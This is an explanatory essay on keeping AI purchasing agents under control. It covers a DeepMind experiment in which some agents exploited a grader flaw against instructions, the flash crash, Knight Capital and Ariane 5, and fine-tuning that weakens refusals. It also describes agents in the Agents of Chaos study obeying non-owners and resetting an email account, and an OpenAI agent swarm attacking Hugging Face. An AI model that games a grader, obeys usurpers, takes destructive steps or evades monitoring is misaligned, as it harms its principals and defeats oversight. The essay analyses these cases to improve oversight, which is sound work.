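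The agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit, but only the grader enforced this. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the first agent to submit an accepted proof claimed the problem permanently, so the others could no longer earn credit for it.

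The run started at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, and then one of them found a flaw in the grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through the library and private messages, and the agents used it to get credit for all 34 remaining problems. A supervisor who checked only an hourly count of solved problems would have mistaken this for excellent progress.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

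- Exploiters, 9% of the agents, ignored the instruction and used the flaw.
- Converts, another 5%, hesitated at first and then cheated too.
- Whistleblowers, 24%, refused to cheat and tried to alert others or repair the system.
- Unaware solvers, 62%, never noticed the exploit and kept working on real proofs while the supply of problems ran out.

The setup gave some honest agents reasons to start submitting false proofs. They saw false proofs enter the library without penalty, and one concluded that the warning was a bluff. Some lost problems they were honestly working on to agents that had spent a fraction of the effort. Because each problem was locked to its first solver, every false proof left honest agents with fewer problems to solve.

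The whistleblowers had noticed and understood the fault, and several acted on it. One audited the library, wrote to three other agents and stopped proving theorems in protest. Another tested the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left the experiment. Others asked the organisers to cancel the false credits and reopen the problems, or proposed technical repairs. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run, and the researchers read them afterwards. The agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or sanction whoever had submitted it.

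Monitoring the channel might not have been enough. Even if a complaint had arrived at once, a person who needed five minutes to see it, ten to check it, five to decide and two to close submissions would have taken 22 minutes. The agents claimed 34 problems in 27 minutes, so at that average pace they would have claimed 28 by then. A mathematician who examined five of the 71 accepted proofs at random would have had a 97% chance of picking at least one false proof, but a sample taken at the end could only have shown that the results needed correcting.

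The DeepMind researchers do not think that repairing the grader would solve the problem. According to The Next Web, they expect a continuing contest between repairs and new exploits, with the exploiters faster and more persistent. They compare the library to a commons, or shared resource, and draw on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern such resources. They recommend graduated sanctions, rules that the participants help to make, and open channels that people can audit. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, they warn that removing legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels".

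The experiment supports one part of this reading well. The whistleblowers could expose the fraud because everyone could see the false proofs, but other agents also learned how to cheat from them. The experiment did not test whether sanctions by agents would have worked. Agents with the power to punish might also punish the innocent, as the lockouts in Anthropic's codebase experiment suggest.

According to The Next Web, the cheating recurred in independent runs, but this was one artificial task with an unusually strong reward for speed. The false credits were reversible, but clearing them would not have removed the method, which agents had saved in their own files.

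### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets had already experienced a failure too fast for human correction. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US securities and futures markets. The report traces the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

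According to the edited summary of the report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began passing them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The higher volume made the selling program sell faster, although few of these trades involved a buyer who kept the contracts. Volume had been a proxy for the market's ability to absorb the sale, but that proxy failed under stress. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

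At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. By then the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, a third of it in the last 15 seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover, even though the selling program ran for about five more minutes.

Individual shares fared worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had automatic pauses of their own, which the sudden fall triggered at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and what risks their firms faced. Some firms traded by hand but could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume, and many firms withdrew completely. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

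The fall in the Dow Jones index on May 6, 2010 was too small to trigger a market-wide trading halt. Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, her testimony to the US Senate as head of the SEC, put the greatest fall at 9.16%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading when the index reached its low at 2:47 p.m., because the rules described by the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011) required no halt for a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m.

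Understanding the crash took much longer than the crash did. Investigators had to reconstruct more than 17 million share trades from one hour, and the regulators' staffs released their findings almost five months later. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but had not caused it.

The exchanges introduced the first remedy in June 2010, before those findings. Under a trial rule, trading in a share paused for at least five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The advisory committee supported the rule but noted that a single erroneous trade could trigger a pause, that the rule did not block that trade, and that trading stayed closed even if buyers returned at once. It therefore recommended adding price bands, which would block trades outside a set range while allowing others to continue, with a full pause only if buyers or sellers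 failed to return. These protections covered share prices and did not limit a trading firm's losses. In 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because of its own faulty software.

### When an automatic brake can replace human speed

The five-second halt worked because people had decided beforehand which price movements were dangerous and how to respond, leaving only detection and the first action to a machine. The exchange could measure the danger directly and stop all trading in the contract at once. Buyers needed only a moment to return, and a five-second delay did almost no harm.

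DeepMind's researchers would have found such a rule harder to write. The obvious measurement was the number of accepted proofs, which the exploit inflated. The agents solved problems slightly less than twice as fast after its discovery, so a brake set to trip when the pace doubled might never have tripped. A rule that closed the library after several independent complaints would have used better evidence, but it would also have let a few mistaken or dishonest agents stop everyone's work.

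False alarms limit the contractor too. If a brake wrongly reacts to one harmless action in 1,000, the 400 agents will trigger it every two and a half minutes. To keep false stops to one a day, the error rate must be no higher than one in 576,000. Operators can tolerate a less accurate brake if it suspends a single order instead of the whole system, but it may miss faults that arise from many orders together, such as the emptying of the regional reserve.

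A pause also has to last long enough for somebody to use it. The advisory committee said the five-second halt had worked well in 2010 but doubted that five seconds would be enough if alarming news caused the fall. It warned of "cascading limits", in which one short halt follows another and only trading programs have time to respond. It asked the CFTC and the exchanges to consider adding a second, longer stage. It also thought the existing market-wide halts of an hour or more were too long for electronic markets and might increase uncertainty. At the contractor, a brake that trips at four in the afternoon and releases after ten minutes would let the agent repeat orders all night.

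Some harm is done before any safeguard can stop it. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may fail with agents, especially when their actions are consequential and irreversible. The exchanges could cancel trades and the hospitals can return gloves, but nobody can take back an anaesthetic that a surgeon's team has already used. People need to approve irreversible actions before they happen, so agents can take them only as fast as people can review them. Five reviewers working around the clock can check 3,600 actions a day at two minutes each, which would limit each of the 400 agents to nine irreversible actions a day.

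## What is lost when designers hand a system to operators

A cap of nine irreversible actions a day protects the hospitals only if the contractor knows which actions are irreversible. The firm learned this while testing the agents, and the hospital group's purchasing department learned more in two years of running them. The contractor receives software, passwords and logs at the handover, but it gets this knowledge only if somebody passes it on.

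### What has to change hands

A new operator needs at least five things:

- The objective and the reasons for it. Suppose the agents never order anaesthetics on a Friday, because deliveries would then arrive while the hospital pharmacies are closed. A contractor that has the rule without the reason may drop it to get a Friday discount.
- The conditions under which the designer tested the system. The firm tested the agents on twelve hospitals that buy by the box. If the contractor adds forty clinics that buy single items, the old test results tell it little about their orders.
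- A full list of access rights. If one supplier account is missing from the list, the contractor cannot suspend orders there. If the purchasing department keeps a working login, the agents may receive conflicting instructions from two operators.
- The dependencies, meaning whatever the system relies on and whatever relies on it. If the hospital group cancels a price feed that it thinks nobody uses, the agents may go on buying at last month's prices.
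- A working way to stop the system and carry on without it. A contractor that has never tried the stop does not know whether it also cancels orders already on their way to suppliers.

These gaps may go unnoticed while the system runs normally. The purchasing agents could work for years with a forgotten login or an untested stop function.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, both designed and ran the software that failed in 2012. Although the software was not handed from one company to another, people at Knight still lacked knowledge they needed about old code. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

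Knight's order router took in a customer's order and sent smaller orders to trading venues until it had filled the original. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to detect when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, anyone who activated the function would start a stream of orders that continued even after the customer's order was filled.

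In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to begin on 1 August. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function Knight meant to delete at the same time. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

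Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, the old code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold a net $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

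Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. It was in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not linked that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

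They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural first response to a fault. Those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version is safe with today's inputs, and Knight had not tested Power Peg since moving the counter seven years before.

The router stayed connected to the market while staff looked for the cause. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also found that Knight's written description of its controls was so incomplete that reviewers had to spend considerable time fixing it before they could assess the controls. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

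The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. It probably could have, but the defective Power Peg function would have remained on any server where a later technician made a similar mistake. Someone who knew about the 2005 change would have had a reason to delete Power Peg years earlier.

### Ariane 5 and software that had always worked

Power Peg became dangerous because Knight changed the code around it. Software can also fail when its code stays the same but its surroundings change, as on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5. On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course after about 37 seconds, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

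One function in that software aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that they could restart an interrupted countdown without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They had used this capability once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but the engineers kept it. The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

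Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than its predecessor. A value that the alignment function calculated from this speed soon exceeded 32,767, the largest number the software's 16-bit format could hold. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, in which a failed unit shuts down and a spare takes over, so the software shut the unit down when the error occurred. The spare ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

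The developers had considered this type of error. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, because protecting all of them would have taken the computer above its workload target. They believed the other three had physical limits or a wide safety margin. The source code did not record why, and the volume of documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier therefore met the specification, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory.

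A ground test with simulated movements would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulation but dropped that plan in 1992. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for that decision but saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as proof that the unit would work. A contractor takes the same risk if it treats two good years at twelve hospitals as proof that the system will work when it connects the forty clinics. A backup ordering agent would not help if it runs on the same model as the first and also misreads single items as boxes.

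The first recommendation in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is that no software function should run during flight unless it is needed. Knight and the Ariane engineers both kept a function that no longer had a purpose. But an operator that removes everything it doesn't understand will also remove the Friday rule for anaesthetics, so the operator needs to know why each function is there.

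### The skill to take over

Even complete documentation is of limited use to people who have never done the work. If the contractor suspends the agents, somebody has to choose suppliers and order infusion bags by telephone. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

Designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Handling abnormal conditions takes more skill than normal running, but skills fade without use, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.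 The contractor's first supervisors, for example, may have spent ten years as buyers, experience that successors who have only watched a dashboard would lack.

A person who takes over also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. At Knight, that preparation would have taken a third to two-thirds of the 45 minutes.

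Watching a system does not keep people ready to control it. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could maintain visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happened. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice, so those systems may need the largest investment in training.

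### Does working with AI erode skill?

A direct measurement comes from doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can help by marking suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using such a program for other patients. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these unassisted examinations before the program was introduced and 22.4% afterward.

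The study was observational, and critics have attacked it on several grounds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after giving it up, a difference well within chance. Without adjustment for differences between patients, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding such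 a polyp, so a moderate loss remains possible.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Polish study has the weaker design, but its doctors are more like supervisors of agents, who have to take over while they still rely on the agents daily.

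Randomised experiments have found short-term effects of AI assistance on unaided performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the larger of two such experiments (585 people analysed), participants given the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. They also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could be due to chance. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that recent experiments of this kind do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

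The evidence is mixed, and it comes from people doing a task themselves rather than supervising agents that do it. It is strong enough to justify an hour of manual ordering every week, which is a small burden on the contractor, but not to predict that the contractor's staff will become helpless.

### When the operator retrains the model

Both the firm and the contractor can change the system after the handover. The contractor may fine-tune the model, training it further on examples the contractor chooses, so that the negotiating agent follows its bargaining style. After that, the contractor can no longer rely on the firm's earlier tests, whatever legal duties it then has.

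Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on entirely harmless examples typically makes it comply with such requests far more often, sometimes after as few as 100 examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to fit the new examples, and if these include no refusals, nothing rewards the model for continuing to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations, including that safety training mostly affects the first words of an answer and a small part of the model's parameters, which would make its effects easy to disturb.

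In *RefusalGuard* (2026), two small models became substantially less safe after ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, though training on harmful material did more damage. A method designed to protect the parts of the model involved in refusing preserved safety much better and kept most of the gain in mathematics. The damage is avoidable, at least in small models, but a contractor has to know about it to choose such a method. If the firm confirmed that the negotiating agent turns down suppliers with forged safety certificates, the contractor should repeat that test after fine-tuning, even if the hundred training examples are only about discounts.

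### When the developer replaces the model

The agents can also change while the contractor does nothing. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so a model would be replaced at least three times during a five-year purchasing contract. A practitioner interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that a new model version can make a whole system better or worse even when its operators change nothing.

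Operators may not even learn that a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one the provider is serving. In a small manual trial for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a check for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests that the provider may have made a silent change, though a model's output also varies from one run to the next.

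Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, carried out 5,760 runs with three models to separate the effect of a new model from ordinary variation between runs. They gave each model the same description of itself as a rule-abiding office assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. In each run, they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a decision from one of 12 regulated fields and challenged its choice. They repeated runs on the same model to measure how much its behaviour varied without a replacement.

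Only some replacements changed the agent's decisions significantly. All three models promised to follow the rules, so an operator that only asked the agent about its principles would have noticed nothing. The description and memories greatly improved one model's compliance but made almost no difference to the other two. A safeguard written into an agent's instructions may therefore work well with the model the designer tested it on and have little effect on its replacement.

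Kang and colleagues wrote the agent's memories themselves, whereas a real replacement inherits the records its predecessor left. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that these records also pass on habits. In a shopping task, a large model normally checked its work and kept track of the budget more often than a small one. After it inherited the small model's history, it did both about as rarely as the small model.

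Averaged over shopping, travel planning and web search, the large model completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the small model's full history and 29.9% with a summary of it, which was less than with its own history. The small model completed 28.6% with the large model's full history but only 14.7% with a summary. The pattern persisted when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, although this does not prove that copied habits caused it. For the contractor, old working notes are both a record and a set of examples, so a new model that reads them may learn to check the budget, or to resend every order that a supplier has not confirmed within a minute.

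An operator can look for such changes by running the old and new versions on the same recorded requests. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between version t and the next as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for a request x, such as acting, refusing or asking a person. If 20 of 1,000 recorded requests have a different outcome, D is about 2%. The contractor's 400 agents take 576,000 actions a day, so about 11,500 of them would turn out differently. Even if all 1,000 outcomes match, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 1,700 actions a day.

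Some of those changes may be improvements, and the measure won't detect others. For example, an order for the wrong catheter counts the same as an order for the right one. The contractor also has to test the changes in combination. If it fine-tunes the old model while the firm tests the new one with the original settings, both can get good results even though no one has tested the new model with the contractor's adjustments.

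### Can a new operator have better control than the designer?

A handover can also bring knowledge that the designer lacked. A contractor that supplies dozens of hospitals may know which suppliers deliver late in winter and which wards hoard gloves. Bainbridge observed that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, and that operators have to fill the gaps because no set of procedures covers every event. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls the variability in how people work an indispensable asset and argues that few of the field's usual solutions would work without it.

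This is a good argument for letting operators adjust supplier lists, delivery times and alarm thresholds, where they can see the result within days and reverse it. It is weaker for changes whose effects depend on how the system works internally. Knight's staff knew the stock market well but made the fault worse because they did not know what the old code would do. The Ariane project had data on its new rocket's trajectory, but the data did not help because nobody put them into the specification or the tests.

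Suppose the contractor wants to remove a limit of 500 boxes per order. If the firm recorded that it set the limit because an earlier model made mistakes with large numbers, the contractor can test whether the current model still makes them and remove the limit if it doesn't. It would then run the system better than the firm did. If the firm recorded no reason, the contractor may spend years splitting orders unnecessarily, or it may remove the only thing that stops one hospital from emptying the regional reserve.

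## Whom the agents obey when operators change or disagree

Suppose the contractor tells the agents to drop the limit of 500 boxes per order. A thief who had copied the contractor's password could send the same message. If the firm builds agents that obey whoever holds the access rights, they would obey the thief as well as the contractor, whereas agents that keep the goals and limits the firm gave them would refuse both.

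| | The new operator is legitimate | The new operator is a usurper |
|---|---|---|
| Agents obey whoever holds the access rights | The operator can correct the designers' mistakes | The usurper gets a working system |
| Agents keep their designers' goals | The designers' mistakes stay in force | The agents resist the usurper |

An operator is legitimate if it has the authority of the principal, here the hospital group. A usurper has access without that authority. If a thief tells obedient agents to order from a sham supplier, they will do it as quickly and thoroughly as they did honest work. After the factory fire, the agents kept seeking low prices against the group's wishes because their goals were fixed.

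Fixed goals protect the group less than the table suggests, because they stop a usurper only where they conflict with the usurper's plans. For example, someone who wants to resell cheap gloves can use agents that already look for cheap gloves without changing their goals. Obedience is safe only if the agents can recognise a legitimate operator. The off-switch game, a mathematical model of when a machine does best to let a person switch it off, assumes that this person is the legitimate operator.

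### Several principals at once

More than one party can have a legitimate claim to direct the same agents. Economists call this the multiple principal problem, or common agency. It extends the principal-agent problem, in which an agent knows more about the work than the principal it acts for and may have different interests. When there are several principals, they also withhold information from one another, and each tries to influence the agent in its own favour.

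Suppose each of the twelve hospitals has its own budget. A monthly review of the agents' orders costs $3,000 and prevents $12,000 of waste, spread evenly across the hospitals. Each hospital would save only $1,000, so none has a reason to pay for the review alone. If all twelve commission their own, they spend $36,000 to prevent the same $12,000 of waste. A joint office could order one review and charge each hospital $250. The contractor would also answer to a single body, which would make it harder for one hospital to offer a private fee for being served first in a shortage.

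When an agent's principals disagree, the agent can end up with more freedom than any of them wants. If Congress and the White House push a US federal agency towards conflicting aims, the agency can side with either one case by case, and it becomes harder for the public to hold the agency to account. AI agents given contradictory instructions have similar freedom unless their developers have decided in advance which instruction the agents should follow.

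### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI settles this with a ranking, which it publishes in its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. The company revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of October 2025, gives the ranks from highest to lowest:

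- Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and no message can override them. Most are prohibitions, and if two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.
- System rules also come from OpenAI, but the company can vary them, for example according to a user's age.
- Developer instructions come from customers who build applications on OpenAI's models.
- User instructions come from the people who use those applications.
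- Guidelines are defaults that context can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.
- Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some.

Within one rank, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts.

If the purchasing agents ran on an OpenAI model, the contractor would hold the developer rank after the handover, even though the firm designed the agents. A nurse who asks the agents for gloves would be a user. The hospital group would have no rank of its own. If the group's old purchasing department had kept a login with the same rank as the contractor's, the agents would follow whichever order limit either of them set last.

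Messages from other agents have no authority when they arrive as tool outputs. The ordering agent should therefore treat a forecasting agent's demand for 5,000 infusion bags as information, unless the contractor has told it to follow such demands. Agents do not always behave this way. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some of them justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing it. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), reports that OpenAI believes training the agents to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent had made them more inclined to defer to one another. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals, so Anderson treats his reading of the incident as somewhat speculative.

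The October 2026 revision added explicit guidance on human oversight and correction (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). On thezvi's reading, the model should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and should flag signs that somebody has compromised its oversight. It should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, so an ordering agent capped at 500 boxes should not ask a second agent to order another 500. The instruction to flag compromised oversight applies directly to usurpers, but it helps only if the warning reaches someone else.

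Anthropic's constitution for Claude stresses character and virtue, while the Model Spec gives rules of action, according to a comparison by thezvi. The October revision may have widened this difference. A model with a settled character has a reason to refuse a usurper who holds valid credentials. But a legitimate operator that disagrees with the model's character then depends on whoever can retrain it. The difference is one of degree, because OpenAI also asks its models to use judgement where instructions give no answer, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026).

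### Twenty researchers and six agents

A published ranking describes what a company wants from its models. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully match its revised guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026). In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed how working agents responded to instructions from people without authority.

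Six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other software. Four used Kimi K2.5 as their model and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, and people could reach it by email and on the chat service Discord. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents, tested them and tried to break them.

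Shapira and colleagues define an agent's owner as the person who first configures it, administers it, and can change or revoke its permissions. A non-owner is anyone who interacts with the agent without administrative authority. In their eleven case studies, agents complied with non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, were vulnerable to false identities, and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. The studies also include a partial system takeover.

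In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to somebody else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher then pressed Ash to delete the relevant email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails and first suggested weaker measures. Eventually it offered to reset its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution, and did so after asking for and receiving the researcher's approval. Ash lost access to its mail and never properly verified that the secret was gone.

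Ash paused for confirmation before a drastic step, as a cautious agent should, but got it from the person who had made the request rather than from the owner, who bore the loss. The agents in this study rarely acted on their own initiative and readily asked people for instructions, even when their owners had told them to work autonomously, but this protects an owner only if the agent asks the owner.

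The agents could also rewrite the files that held their operating instructions, so a non-owner who persuaded an agent to change them could keep influencing it after the conversation ended. For the contractor, a supplier's email that leads the negotiating agent to record a new "standing rule" would be more serious than one that wins a single order.

The agents did not obey everyone, and the study reports some attempts that failed. It gives no failure rates because Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, and one example of each is enough for that. They also made the agents easier to attack than a careful operator would. They gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line and, against OpenClaw's security advice, let untrusted people use the agents' communication channels. A contractor could avoid some of these weaknesses by following the advice, but its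 negotiating agent has to read messages from suppliers, who are outsiders with their own interests.

The study's definition of an owner suits a person who sets up a personal assistant. In the purchasing system, the firm configured the agents, the contractor administers them, and the hospital group chooses the contractor. No single party meets the whole definition, so it is unclear whom an agent should ask for confirmation.

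### How control passes to someone else

A sale can change who gives the agents orders without changing any passwords. Suppose a glove manufacturer buys the contractor that runs purchasing agents for hospitals. The staff and the contract stay the same, and the new owner may lawfully run the company. But if it tells the agents to buy only its own gloves, it acts against the hospitals they serve. An operator can thus be entitled to give most instructions but not all, and agents that check only who is logged in will not detect the instructions it has no right to give.

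Staff turnover causes more ordinary confusion about who is giving instructions. A buyer who leaves may keep a working login and still appear to have authority. If her successor uses the same login, the records attribute his instructions to her. The contractor can prevent most of this by closing old accounts promptly. Agents also need their own identities, and OpenAI counts agent identity among its means of running persistent agents.

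Openly releasing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, goes much further. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and retrain the model. With open weights, the hospital group could have hired another company to retrain the agents after the factory fire. But people who want to remove the developer's safeguards can do so too, and the developer cannot take back the copies. Anderson warns that open-weight models rely on refusals for protection and remain highly vulnerable. Open release therefore makes it easier to correct the designers' mistakes but gives up most of the protection against usurpers.

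A thief who steals the contractor's password can use the agents, but they still run on the contractor's systems, so the contractor can end the intrusion by changing the password once it notices. If the thief instead copies the model's weights, they can run the model on other machines, where neither the contractor nor the model's developer can switch it off.

An order of authority offers little protection if someone steals the model. In OpenAI's scheme, the application around the model labels each message as coming from OpenAI, a developer or a user. A thief who runs a stolen copy controls the application and can give any message the highest label. The root rules would still have some effect, because OpenAI trains its models to follow them. But the thief can also retrain the model, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

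People can use deception to make agents serve their goals without the model changing hands. In November 2025, as Anderson recounts, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used a system of Claude agents for a cyber-espionage campaign. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the tasks as harmful. Anthropic was still the model's provider, but the agents served the hackers' goals for the length of the campaign. An order of authority sets how much weight a model should give a customer's instructions, but it doesn't help the model identify the customer or the purpose of the work.

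### Obedience against fixed values

The main argument for obedience is that designers make mistakes and circumstances change. In a passage of the new Model Spec quoted by thezvi, OpenAI argues that a model which privately decides what people "really" want replaces their judgement with its own and so undermines their agency. OpenAI also criticises purely literal obedience because it fails in cases nobody foresaw. The model should raise what people may have overlooked and leave the decision to them.

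Against this stands the harm that a usurper can do with obedient agents. Neither consideration wins for every instruction, as a small calculation shows. Let q be the probability that an instruction comes from someone who has no right to give it. Let U be the harm if the agents obey such a person, and L the harm if they refuse a legitimate operator. Obeying costs qU on average and refusing costs (1 − q)L, so obedience is better when

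qU < (1 − q)L.

Suppose one instruction in 500 is false. Obeying a false instruction to change a supplier's bank account costs $200,000, while refusing a genuine one costs $100 in late fees. For a change to a delivery date, the corresponding costs are $2,000 and $500. The agents could also ask the contractor's staff to telephone a known number first. Suppose the call costs $20, catches 95% of false instructions and never blocks a genuine one.

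| Instruction | Average cost of obeying | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bank account for a supplier | $400 | $100 | $40 |
| New delivery date | $4 | $499 | $20 |

The agents should check before they change a bank account but obey without checking when somebody moves a delivery. OpenAI's examples are similar. In one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026), an agent may pay a supplier's recurring bills of under $5,000 without asking, but must still stop in a case involving the supplier's bank details.

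These numbers will change, because impostors target the instructions that nobody checks. If they learn that the agents accept new delivery dates without question, more of those instructions will be false, and checking becomes the cheaper policy once the false share passes about one in 95. The calculation also assumes that the agents can telephone someone trustworthy. If the model weights are stolen, they can't, because the thief answers every question they ask. An agent then has only its training to go by, which is when the case for some fixed values is strongest.

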